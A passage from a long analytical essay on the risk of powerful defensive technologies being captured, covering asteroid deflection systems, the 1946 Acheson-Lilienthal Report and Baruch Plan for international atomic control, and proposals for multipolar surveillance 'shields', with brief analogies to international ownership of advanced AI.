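In 1994 opportunities to redirect a large asteroid into the Earth were rare. Astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometer across whose orbits cross the Earth's, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to be redirected. But about 2,000 probably existed, so once a survey had found nearly all of them, an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one. Such a survey makes it safe to delay building the defense, but it would also show attackers which asteroids they could use as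 weapons.

Fear of retaliation might not stop someone from using a planetary defense system as a weapon. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany, including what its people needed to survive, and Sagan and Ostro doubted that the threat of a nuclear counterstrike would have deterred him. They briefly considered limiting the technology to the United Nations, or distributing it among many nations so that one could counter misuse by another, but called both ideas "wildly unrealistic at present". They gave little argument for this beyond the state of world politics in 1994, so this part of their case is weaker than the arithmetic.

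Waiting to build a deflection system until it is needed would greatly reduce the time in which someone could capture it. One estimate put the odds against finding an asteroid that must be deflected during the 21st century at 5,000 to 1. If a system takes 20 years to build and use, and the world builds one only when it finds a threat, the system will exist for an average of 20 ÷ 5,000 years per century, or about a day and a half. A permanent system would exist for the whole century, so waiting cuts the time available for capture by a factor of 25,000. If governments instead start building whenever an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth, they will build about 100 systems for every real impact. Even if every project runs for the full 20 years, waiting still cuts the time available for capture by a factor of 250.

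### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

The writers Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox had described the danger of someone steering an asteroid into Earth in 1964, and during the Cold War people sometimes called it "Ivan's Hammer". *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that Sagan exaggerated the danger. Its main points are that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, that asteroids are slow weapons, and that people who want to kill on that scale have cheaper ways to do it.

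Geometry supports the claim about aiming. To save the planet from an asteroid heading for its center, a defender has to shift the asteroid's path by a little more than the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, and pushing too hard does no harm. An attacker using an asteroid that would otherwise miss by a million kilometers has to shift its path about 150 times as far and be accurate to within about 0.6%, although the Earth's gravity would help slightly. Hitting a particular country would require far more precision. But an attacker can choose an asteroid that already passes close, and could use the herding method to correct errors after each explosion. Judging by the 60 megatons for 1991 OA, the greatest obstacle seems to be precision, not explosive power.

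The slowness of asteroids is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use them for coercion. Founders Pledge quotes *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a 2002 study by the American research organization RAND, according to which an attacker who waited a month or two could routinely find an asteroid that would do as much damage as a nuclear weapon with a yield from tens of kilotons to many megatons. But the asteroid would take months at best to arrive after the decision to attack, and by then the political dispute might have changed completely. RAND concluded that for countries with nuclear arsenals, asteroid weapons "might be of only academic interest".

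A group that wants to kill as many people as possible would not mind the indiscriminate damage of an asteroid impact. But Founders Pledge argues that anyone who could move a large asteroid acting alone could probably make simpler weapons of mass destruction, and that contagious biological weapons would be much cheaper.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would build a deflection system in order to attack. It is a weaker reason to doubt that anyone would capture one, because someone who seizes a finished system does not have to pay for it. Founders Pledge considers this possibility in an appendix. Hackers who took over a deflection mission would still have trouble aiming the asteroid, but they could disable the mission while a real asteroid was on its way and demand concessions for restoring it. They could do the same to a system built at the last minute.

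Founders Pledge also points out that if an attacker has deflection technology, the defenders may have it too, and could push the asteroid away again. A policy of waiting weakens that argument, because if every law-abiding country has put off building such a system, the defenders will have to build one while the asteroid is on its way. The months or years of travel might be long enough, but only if somebody notices the change of course early.

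The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that states confined to the Earth have little use for asteroids as weapons, but he expects this to change if people settle the solar system. Founders Pledge quotes his book *Dark Skies* (2020), in which he calls fears of asteroid bombardment "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". Mining companies might move asteroids routinely. A settlement on Mars could bombard the Earth without suffering the resulting change in climate. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity, so attacking the Earth from Mars would be easier than the reverse.

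Founders Pledge replies that even then, asteroids would be clumsy weapons. An asteroid travelling at the speed of one of the fastest known would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, while a beam weapon would strike far sooner and could fire again. Political divisions might also remain between countries on Earth rather than form between planets. Both sides are guessing about societies that do not exist. But if Deudney is right, waiting would work only for a time, because ordinary commerce would eventually create the technology whether or not anyone wanted a shield.

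### Moving the danger from one country to another

Kendal and colleagues agree that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear that asteroids could be used as weapons. They worry more about what happens when a government tries in good faith to deflect one.

When astronomers first discover a possible asteroid impact, they can only narrow its location to a "risk corridor", a strip that crosses some countries and misses many others. If a mission fails to push the asteroid far enough, the impact may move from one country to another. Early calculations for 2024 YR4, an asteroid that might have hit the Earth in 2032, showed a possible impact site in India. If that danger had remained, a mission to protect India might have put another country along the corridor at greater risk.

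The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space created the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. Their members include national space agencies and research institutions, but not every country takes part. Participants in the planning group's legal discussions concluded that shifting risk from one region to another would be "extremely problematic". Yet no body has a mandate to decide when such a shift would be acceptable, and the planning group has noted that no country seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defense.

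The law gives governments a reason to hold back. The Liability Convention of 1972 doesn't require any state to launch a mission, but it makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. Lawyers disagree about whether the convention would cover a deflected asteroid. Nuclear explosives raise further problems because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricts nuclear explosions in space and the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to station nuclear weapons in orbit.

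Kendal and colleagues think a country that expected to be hit, and did not trust others to help, would probably act alone. While the asteroid 2024 YR4 was in the news, China was reportedly advertising for experts to join a new planetary defense team. A country with the only suitable rocket could also bargain over where to send an incoming asteroid. Threatening to do nothing might give it enough leverage without aiming the asteroid at anyone.

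Kendal and colleagues want countries to agree on the rules before an emergency. If countries approved a sufficiently detailed plan by consensus, the launch might legally count as procured by all of them, whichever one carried it out. They would then share the liability, and other countries would have less reason to suspect a hidden weapons program. Kendal and colleagues admit that current legal practice probably would not support this reading. But their proposal shows that countries that put off building a defense still have to decide in advance who may use it.

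They also suggest that defending against asteroids before anyone finds a particular threat could be like vaccination, which protects people from diseases they may never catch. The comparison leaves out the risk of capture, since nobody can take over a person's vaccine and use it against somebody else.

### How much warning is enough

Waiting is safe when the warning time is longer than the time needed to agree on a plan, build the defense and let it take effect. A nudge can take years to shift an asteroid far enough to miss Earth, and reaching an agreement might take longer than building the rocket.

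| Danger | Likely warning | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least a kilometer wide | Decades or centuries | A survey and agreed rules |
| Asteroid found as late as 2024 YR4 | About eight years | Also a tested method and a suitable rocket |
| Comet from the outer solar system | A few months | A defense that is ready or nearly ready |
| Hostile replicators | Perhaps a week | Detectors and factories at least, possibly a complete shield |

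The case for waiting is strongest for large asteroids, and the evidence for it has improved since 1994. According to Kendal and colleagues, most surveys suggest that no asteroid a kilometer or more across is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Astronomers know much less about those under 200 meters, especially those under 140. These smaller asteroids would devastate a region rather than the whole world, but that might still worry the region's government.

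Waiting until a shield is needed could leave too little time to stop a comet. Astronomers discovered the comet NEOWISE, whose solid core is about 5 kilometers wide, in March 2020, and it passed the Earth that July. It would have been an existential threat had it been on course to hit. Sagan and Ostro knew about this gap in their argument. They thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. If the odds against a serious impact are 5,000 to 1 per century, the risk from comets would be about one in 20,000. They preferred to live with that risk because a defense against comets would probably cost more than civilization could afford and would create dangers that seemed even less acceptable.

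Earlier warning and faster response would both make waiting safer without keeping an arsenal ready. Sagan and Ostro suggested that detectors far from the Sun might eventually spot comets much earlier. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, so engineers facing an emergency would have a tested technique to build on. Kendal and colleagues describe a newer proposal to break an asteroid apart with a series of high-speed projectiles, so that the atmosphere burns up the fragments. Existing commercial rockets could launch the projectiles at short notice. But each test or improvement also shortens the time someone would need to turn the technology into a weapon.

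If a threat arrives before anyone is prepared, governments will have to build the shield in a panic, with little time to design controls. Its operators may then find reasons to keep it after the danger has passed. Bostrom's argument for beginning surveillance in calm times applies here.

Public fear could also lead to the shield being built too soon. Sagan and Ostro imagined the public looking at maps of near-Earth space filled with the orbits of 30,000 asteroids and comets. Thousands of these objects would pass closer than the Moon before astronomers found one that was about to hit. People might demand protection from threats that did not exist, and the defense establishment, already attracted to using nuclear weapons against asteroids, might be glad to provide it. Sagan and Ostro proposed that NASA calculate the orbits accurately and explain the real risk to the public.

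## The case for joint ownership: from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

By 1946 the United States had already built and used atomic weapons, so delaying their development was not an option. American officials generally accepted that their monopoly would end, but disagreed about whether it would last five more years or twenty. Because a race between many countries might end in war, the remaining possibility was joint ownership, with an international body holding the technology on everyone's behalf.

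In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They visited the bomb plants and worked on little else for seven weeks. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed proposal for international control produced in the United States.

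### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started with the idea most people had at the time, which was that countries would promise not to make atomic bombs, each would develop atomic power for itself, and international inspectors would check that nobody cheated. They unanimously rejected this, mainly because power and bombs require most of the same steps. A country could mine uranium, build reactors and collect plutonium for peaceful purposes, then change its mind. Inspectors would have to judge its intentions, and until it began making weapons there might be nothing illegal for them to find.

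The inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they checked, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that uses an unfamiliar process. An agency that only inspected would do no research, so it would soon fall behind.

Human nature would make inspection harder still. By one estimate, a single uranium diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Local people would resent them, and officials might bribe or threaten them. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and the consultants compared the likely recruits to the men who joined Prohibition squads.

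Even a country that wanted to keep its promise might cheat, because it could not be sure its neighbors were keeping theirs. The consultants still thought inspection was vital, but they wanted to give the inspectors a much simpler question to answer.

### An authority that owns the dangerous steps

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN agency that would itself carry out every dangerous step in developing atomic energy. Since nobody else could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a "red light", and inspectors would not have to determine what the uranium was for.

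The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Engineers can make bomb fuel from thorium, but only if they start with a fairly large amount of uranium. Rich uranium deposits form only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would know roughly where to look. The consultants admitted that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, protection would be "vastly more difficult".

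The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Other activities could stay in national or private hands.

| Only the Authority | Countries and companies, with light supervision where needed |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
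| Separating uranium-235 | Running small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Denatured fuel would contain an added isotope that made it hard to use in a bomb but still let it power a reactor. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They expected the Authority's own plants to generate about half of all atomic power and others to generate the rest.

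Denaturing was the weakest part of the design. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and other scientists criticized it as soon as the report became public. Without it, power reactors would be classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have to either own almost the whole industry or go back to judging other people's intentions.

The Authority would have done only part of a shield's job. It would have watched for forbidden mines and factories and decided which activities were dangerous and which were safe, but governments would have had to deal with any violator. It would have had no army to turn on anyone. However, it would have been the only body in the world allowed to study atomic explosives, because the consultants thought it had to know more about bombs than any violator did. A faction that took over the Authority from inside would have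 had the fuel, factories and knowledge to make the world's only atomic bombs.

The consultants said less about this danger than about seizure by a country. They wanted the staff to come from many nations, and they wanted a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also expected the boundary between dangerous and safe to move as science advanced, but they did not settle which changes would need the approval of individual nations and which the Authority could make alone. If the Authority could make these changes alone, it could have shut down a country's reactors by reclassifying them as dangerous. This power would have been much like that of the board of scientists that kept the list of dangerous organisms.

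### What happens if a country seizes a plant

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory, where that country's army could seize it. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants, and said that a UN guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.

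The chapter on organization, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces in full, explains why this should discourage a seizure. The seizing country would gain no immediate military advantage, and everyone would see what it had done. It would then need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, giving other countries time to prepare. To maximize this delay, the Authority would keep its stockpiles small, store material in forms unsuitable for bombs, and design its plants to be hard to convert.

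Suppose the Authority has similar plants in three countries, and one country seizes its plant. It needs 12 months to make a useful number of bombs. If the other two notice within a week and take over their own plants, they are only a week behind. But if the first country has already secretly made everything except the fuel and needs only six months, its lead grows to about half a year. Dispersal therefore works only if inspectors can also find secret preparations.

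Dispersal also makes seizures more likely, because more countries have a plant to seize. If each host had a 1-in-500 chance of seizing its plant in a given year, a single host would do so about once in 500 years on average, but five hosts would produce about one seizure a century. In terms of the earlier inequality, dispersal raises *c*, the yearly probability of capture, to reduce *M*, the harm from capture. With five hosts, it is worthwhile only if each seizure does less than a fifth as much harm. The consultants had good reason to expect that, since a single host would have gained a monopoly, while one host among five would gain a lead of a few weeks or months. Hosts should also be less tempted to seize a plant when they have less to gain.

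Countries without a plant would get the warning but not the means to respond. If the system collapsed, several countries would be about a year away from a bomb instead of several years. The consultants accepted this because they thought other countries would eventually build bombs anyway.

Their argument also relies on the year's delay between seizing a uranium plant and making a weapon with it. An armed satellite is already a weapon, so a country that seized one might use it before anyone else had time to respond.

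### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and insisted on a plan of his own. He kept the report's Authority, its division between dangerous and safe activities, and its dispersal of plants. In his speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who broke the rules. The offenses included having an atomic bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, and deliberately interfering with its work.

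Each of the five great powers could normally veto a punishment at the United Nations. Baruch told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and wanted to remove that right for atomic offenses. His reason was that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace all thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, even by declaring war. A great power would not submit to punishment just because it had lost a vote. But removing the veto would have let a majority lawfully authorize a war against the Soviet Union, so Baruch's demand made the treaty harder for the Soviets to accept without making it much easier to enforce.

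Baruch also gave private companies a larger role. The consultants had wanted the Authority to mine and refine all uranium itself, but Baruch let the form of control vary from one deposit to another. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as shifting responsibility for mining and refining to private industry.

The most contentious feature was the timetable. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and countries had agreed on punishments. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, the Soviets would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have walked away after the first stage having given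 up very little.

This advantage was already present in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants had also wanted to begin with uranium, and they assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would still be in a favorable position. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at any particular time. Baruch's version was harsher in tone and firmer about punishment, but under both versions the United States would have given up its bombs late.

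### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Making or using them would become a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own laws. One UN committee would organize the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure countries followed the agreement. The Security Council, with its veto intact, would oversee both committees.

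| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| Who controls uranium mining? | The Authority | The Authority, with a larger role for private companies | Each country |
| When do the American bombs go? | At a stage to be negotiated | After the controls are working | Within three months |
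| Who can veto action against a violator? | Left open | Nobody | Any of the five great powers |

Gromyko's proposal had the same faults that had led the consultants to reject a simple ban. The United States would have destroyed its bombs and then trusted a government that allowed very little inspection. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe the Soviet Union did not expect the Americans to agree and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

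The Soviet objection to Baruch's plan was stronger than the Soviet alternative. The Authority was supposed to belong to everyone, but if it decided by majority vote, whoever had the majority would control it. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the United States clearly had the majority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American". If he was right, the Americans would have controlled the Authority from the first day without needing to capture it.

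The Soviet government also had reason to fear what the Authority's surveyors would find. Several American generals and public figures favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Such an attack was difficult partly because American planners did not know where the targets were, and an international survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would have helped locate them. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot even proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Under that ultimatum, a single guardian would have used a plan for joint ownership to impose its will.

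OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history of the atomic bomb, dates the vote on Baruch's proposal to December 31, 1946. Ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet delegation said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Since the plan could not work without Soviet consent, everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. The ten-to-nothing vote was a diplomatic success for Baruch, but it also showed the Soviet Union that it could expect to be outvoted often in the Authority.

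Talks dragged on into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that its design was flawed. It had to move in stages from one side having the bomb to neither having it, and any order of stages gave one side an advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a conflict between transparency and security. The United States wanted enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret program, but that much access would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both countries. Better drafting could have clarified the vague parts of the plan, such as what to do with the existing bombs, but it could not have resolved this conflict.

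Timing may also have mattered. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone had used it. Roosevelt did not act on this advice and began to suspect that Bohr was a security risk. By the time Baruch presented his plan, newspapers had reported on a Soviet spy ring, and the former allies were quarreling over Iran and eastern Europe. After August 1945, Stalin had also committed fully to building a bomb. Approaching the Soviets earlier would have avoided some of these problems, but Bohr had not worked out how international control would operate, and Soviet spies were already at work by 1943.

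American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In 1944, the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. From late 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. He controlled most of the secret information, so his opinion carried great weight with Truman. A government that expects to keep its lead for 20 years has little reason to give it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

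Many people have accused one side or the other of bad faith, and there is evidence against both. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating only for propaganda. Baruch wanted a deal only if the United States did not have to make substantial compromises. UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

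The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union even to inspect, and the original report called for much more than inspection. An international agency would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium, run the mines and operated any dangerous plants there.

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances would have led to success, such as equal military power on both sides, a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position, or far greater fear of an arms race. They cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about American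 decisions than Soviet ones.

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have defeated any design, so the plan's failure is weak evidence about whether dispersal would have worked among countries that wanted it to. It is better evidence of how hard such an arrangement is to start. The United States did not want to disarm before it could inspect the Soviet Union, which did not want to be inspected while the United States was still armed.

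### Bringing the model back

People still propose joint ownership for technologies that might be as dangerous as the bomb. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted a single international administration for molecular manufacturing, the technology Drexler had described. An administration modeled on the atomic plan could own the factories that can make anything, including copies of themselves. Everyone else would use restricted versions, similar to Drexler's limited assemblers, much as they would have used denatured fuel under the atomic plan.

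Molecular manufacturing, however, has no equivalent of uranium. Replicators would need only common materials, which is close to the case of clay and iron that worried the consultants in 1946. The administration could not control the technology by controlling mines, so it would have to look for hidden, possibly very small factories. Dispersal would also give less protection, because a country that seized an unrestricted factory might multiply it in days instead of spending a year making bombs.

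Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan partly for lessons on governing AI, and they list several differences between nuclear technology and AI that bear on joint ownership. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies are developing most AI, so a joint owner would have to take it over from them or buy them out. AI also has many more peaceful uses, which makes it harder to set aside a small dangerous part for an international body to own. Controlling the supply of nuclear materials without disrupting industry also appears easier than doing the same for AI.

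AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way that affects dispersal. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's power. Suppose an international body owned the most advanced AI systems and kept copies in data centers in several countries. A member that seized its copy could use it the same day, without the delay that a uranium plant imposes. The other members would have copies too, but if a small lead in AI can grow into a large one, even a few weeks' head start might matter.

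Any such body would also have to settle who could veto its decisions. If every member had a veto, a member that seized a data center could block the response to the seizure. If a majority decided, countries that expected to be outvoted would have the same reason to stay out that the Soviet Union had. A rule requiring a majority in each of two rival blocs would protect both from being outvoted, but either bloc could prevent action against its own members.

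Campaigners and commentators have drawn different lessons from 1946. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, treats the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity, and recommends designing agreements that make it easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is an example of the partial approach. It is much weaker than the Authority would have been, and countries keep their own reactors and uranium plants. Its inspectors therefore have to work out what a lawful owner intends to do, which is the problem the consultants wanted to avoid.

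## The case for many overlapping shields

The Baruch Plan failed largely because rivals would not accept one authority above them both. Supporters of overlapping shields assume rivalry and try to use it. Several states or alliances would each have their own shield, all protecting the same area. Each would watch the others as closely as it watched for plagues or replicators. If someone captured one shield, the owners of the others could combine against it.

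### One controller, one point of failure

Robin Hanson objects to any single world authority, however well it behaves at first. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. A world government would have to go far longer without a suicidal mood. When one of many powers destroys itself, deliberately or through bad judgment, others take its place and resources, but a world government would have no other power to replace it.

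Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that governments do not change mood at random, and that elections and legislatures slow them down. One reader arbitrarily assumed that a world government would have the same yearly suicide rate as ordinary people, 13.42 per 100,000. At that rate, it would have a 98.67% chance of surviving a century but only a 26.1% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Another reader pointed out that the United States and Russia might already be able to destroy everyone else along with themselves, so it might be safer to have fewer such powers. If five powers could each end civilization, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be about five times as high as with one. Hanson's argument therefore supports overlapping shields only if no single shield can destroy the world.

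In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries about a world government that works too well. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from rising, even as civilization slowly shrank toward extinction.

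Bryan Caplan makes a more historical argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the Soviet Union and Maoist China did not stay totalitarian. He argues that Communist rule softened because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth, not because the old policies had become unsustainable. Communist rule had been very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

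Caplan thinks this change of heart happened mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such a regime last longer, because the greatest threat to it comes from secret skeptics inside the ruling party.

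He gave rough estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. The last column below spreads each estimate evenly over the first 1,000 years.

| Caplan's assumption | Chance over 1,000 years | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% | 0.001 in 1,000 |
| No assumption | 5% | 0.05 in 1,000 |
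| The number of countries falls to one | 25% | 0.29 in 1,000 |

Caplan's figure for a world merged into a single country is within the first section's thresholds for capture risk if capture is as bad as the catastrophe, but about three times too high if capture is ten times as bad. His figure for a world that keeps its separate countries is low enough even if capture is a hundred times as bad. The comparison is rough, partly because most of the danger in a unified world would come after the merger.

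Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. But he wanted people who call for world unity against such threats to consider whether unity might be the greater threat.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it went bad, no free countries would be left as a "safety valve". He also thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI before one country could use it to subdue everyone else. If Caplan is right, Drexler's leading force would soon lose its advantage.

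However, Caplan does not think having several powers is enough. He thinks a few totalitarian states could also be very stable, like the three warring empires in George Orwell's *1984*, because none of them would show the others' officials a better way to live. Overlapping shields would provide his safety valve only if free societies controlled some of them.

A single controller would also attract people who want to abuse its power, and the Foresight Institute gives Google as an example of how they can succeed even when the people running the system mean well. Google collected an enormous amount of personal information in one place, and several attempts to encrypt Gmail failed. A foreign state then hacked the company, and the US government obtained customer data through national security letters, which are official demands for records.

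### How multipolar active shields would work

The most complete plan for overlapping shields is in *Gaming the Future*, a book co-written by Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute. It proposes dividing control of Drexler's active shield among many parties, an arrangement it calls "multipolar active shields".

Monitoring comes first, with sensors that would record how people use dangerous technologies. The recordings would be encrypted. Software would search them for triggers that all the parties had agreed on, and people would see a recording only if it contained one. The Foresight Institute cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it.

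Four cryptographic tools might make this possible:

- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. Some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture shows a suspect.
- A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Operators could use one to show that they were looking only for the agreed triggers.
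- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties work out a joint result without showing one another their data.
- Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included.

The amount of monitoring would still be extraordinary. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to watch for, because few people have private reasons to handle uranium or do anything that looks like a nuclear test. Biological and molecular weapons might come from small laboratories with general-purpose equipment, so the sensors would have to work at the scale of molecules and might have to monitor people's homes.

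Encryption also cannot show whether a sensor's readings are true. Blockchain engineers call this the oracle problem. The Foresight Institute thinks it will become pressing only after people have solved the other problems, but false readings are an obvious way to weaponize a shield. The foreign minister who hinted that a neighbor's port was giving odd readings would have been more convincing with a sensor that produced them on demand.

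The Foresight Institute wants a worldwide network of scientists to decide openly what counts as a trigger, much as Robert Reid has proposed that local researchers could jointly maintain "weather maps" of dangerous germs. The institute also hopes to prepare for some threats before they exist. Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology long before they can build it, which would give them time to test defenses.

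The machines that neutralize threats would follow published rules. The United States set some precedent for this kind of sharing when it offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing rogue launches. Once the parties had agreed on the rules and tested them in simulations, they would switch on their shields together. Every machine that could kill would carry a recorder like a police body camera, and the footage would become public after a delay. The Foresight Institute would accept twenty years at first and try to negotiate a shorter delay later.

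The parties would be "mutually suspicious", meaning that none would rely on the others to stay honest. In the earlier example, a general seized the only teams able to sterilize buildings. Suppose instead that five alliances each have sensors and teams in every region, so the general controls a fifth of the world's force instead of all of it. When the general's teams seal a parliament, the other four alliances test their own air samples, find nothing and send their teams to reopen it.

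The Foresight Institute compares this to Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants each keep a copy of the same records and check changes against the same rules, so that none can cheat alone. The comparison is limited because a computer can reject a false record with very little work, while a shield might have to fight a battle over a city. Sharing rules also exposes every shield to the same failure. If the board of scientists from the earlier example gained control of the list of triggers, all five shields would enforce its definition of a threat.

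### ThinThread and the gaps in the design

The Foresight Institute's main example of restrained surveillance is a system that the US National Security Agency chose not to use. In its account, William Binney, a senior official at the agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency canceled the program and eventually replaced it with one that had no such protections. Surveillance requests still had to go through a special court, which approved almost all of them.

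This is only one case, but it suggests that better cryptography will not be enough. Any government that can build a monitoring system with restraints can also build one without them, and may prefer to. The Foresight Institute recognizes that this applies to both the United States and China, and that a balanced world would require them to give up considerable military power.

Misuse of data would also be hard for the other parties to detect. They could see a shield attack somebody without good reason, but they could not see from outside that its operators were secretly decrypting private recordings. Inspectors would have to examine the system from within, which is difficult when it is designed to keep secrets. The general could exploit this before making any visible move. He might read the private messages of commanders in two other alliances and find enough to blackmail them into staying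 out of the fight.

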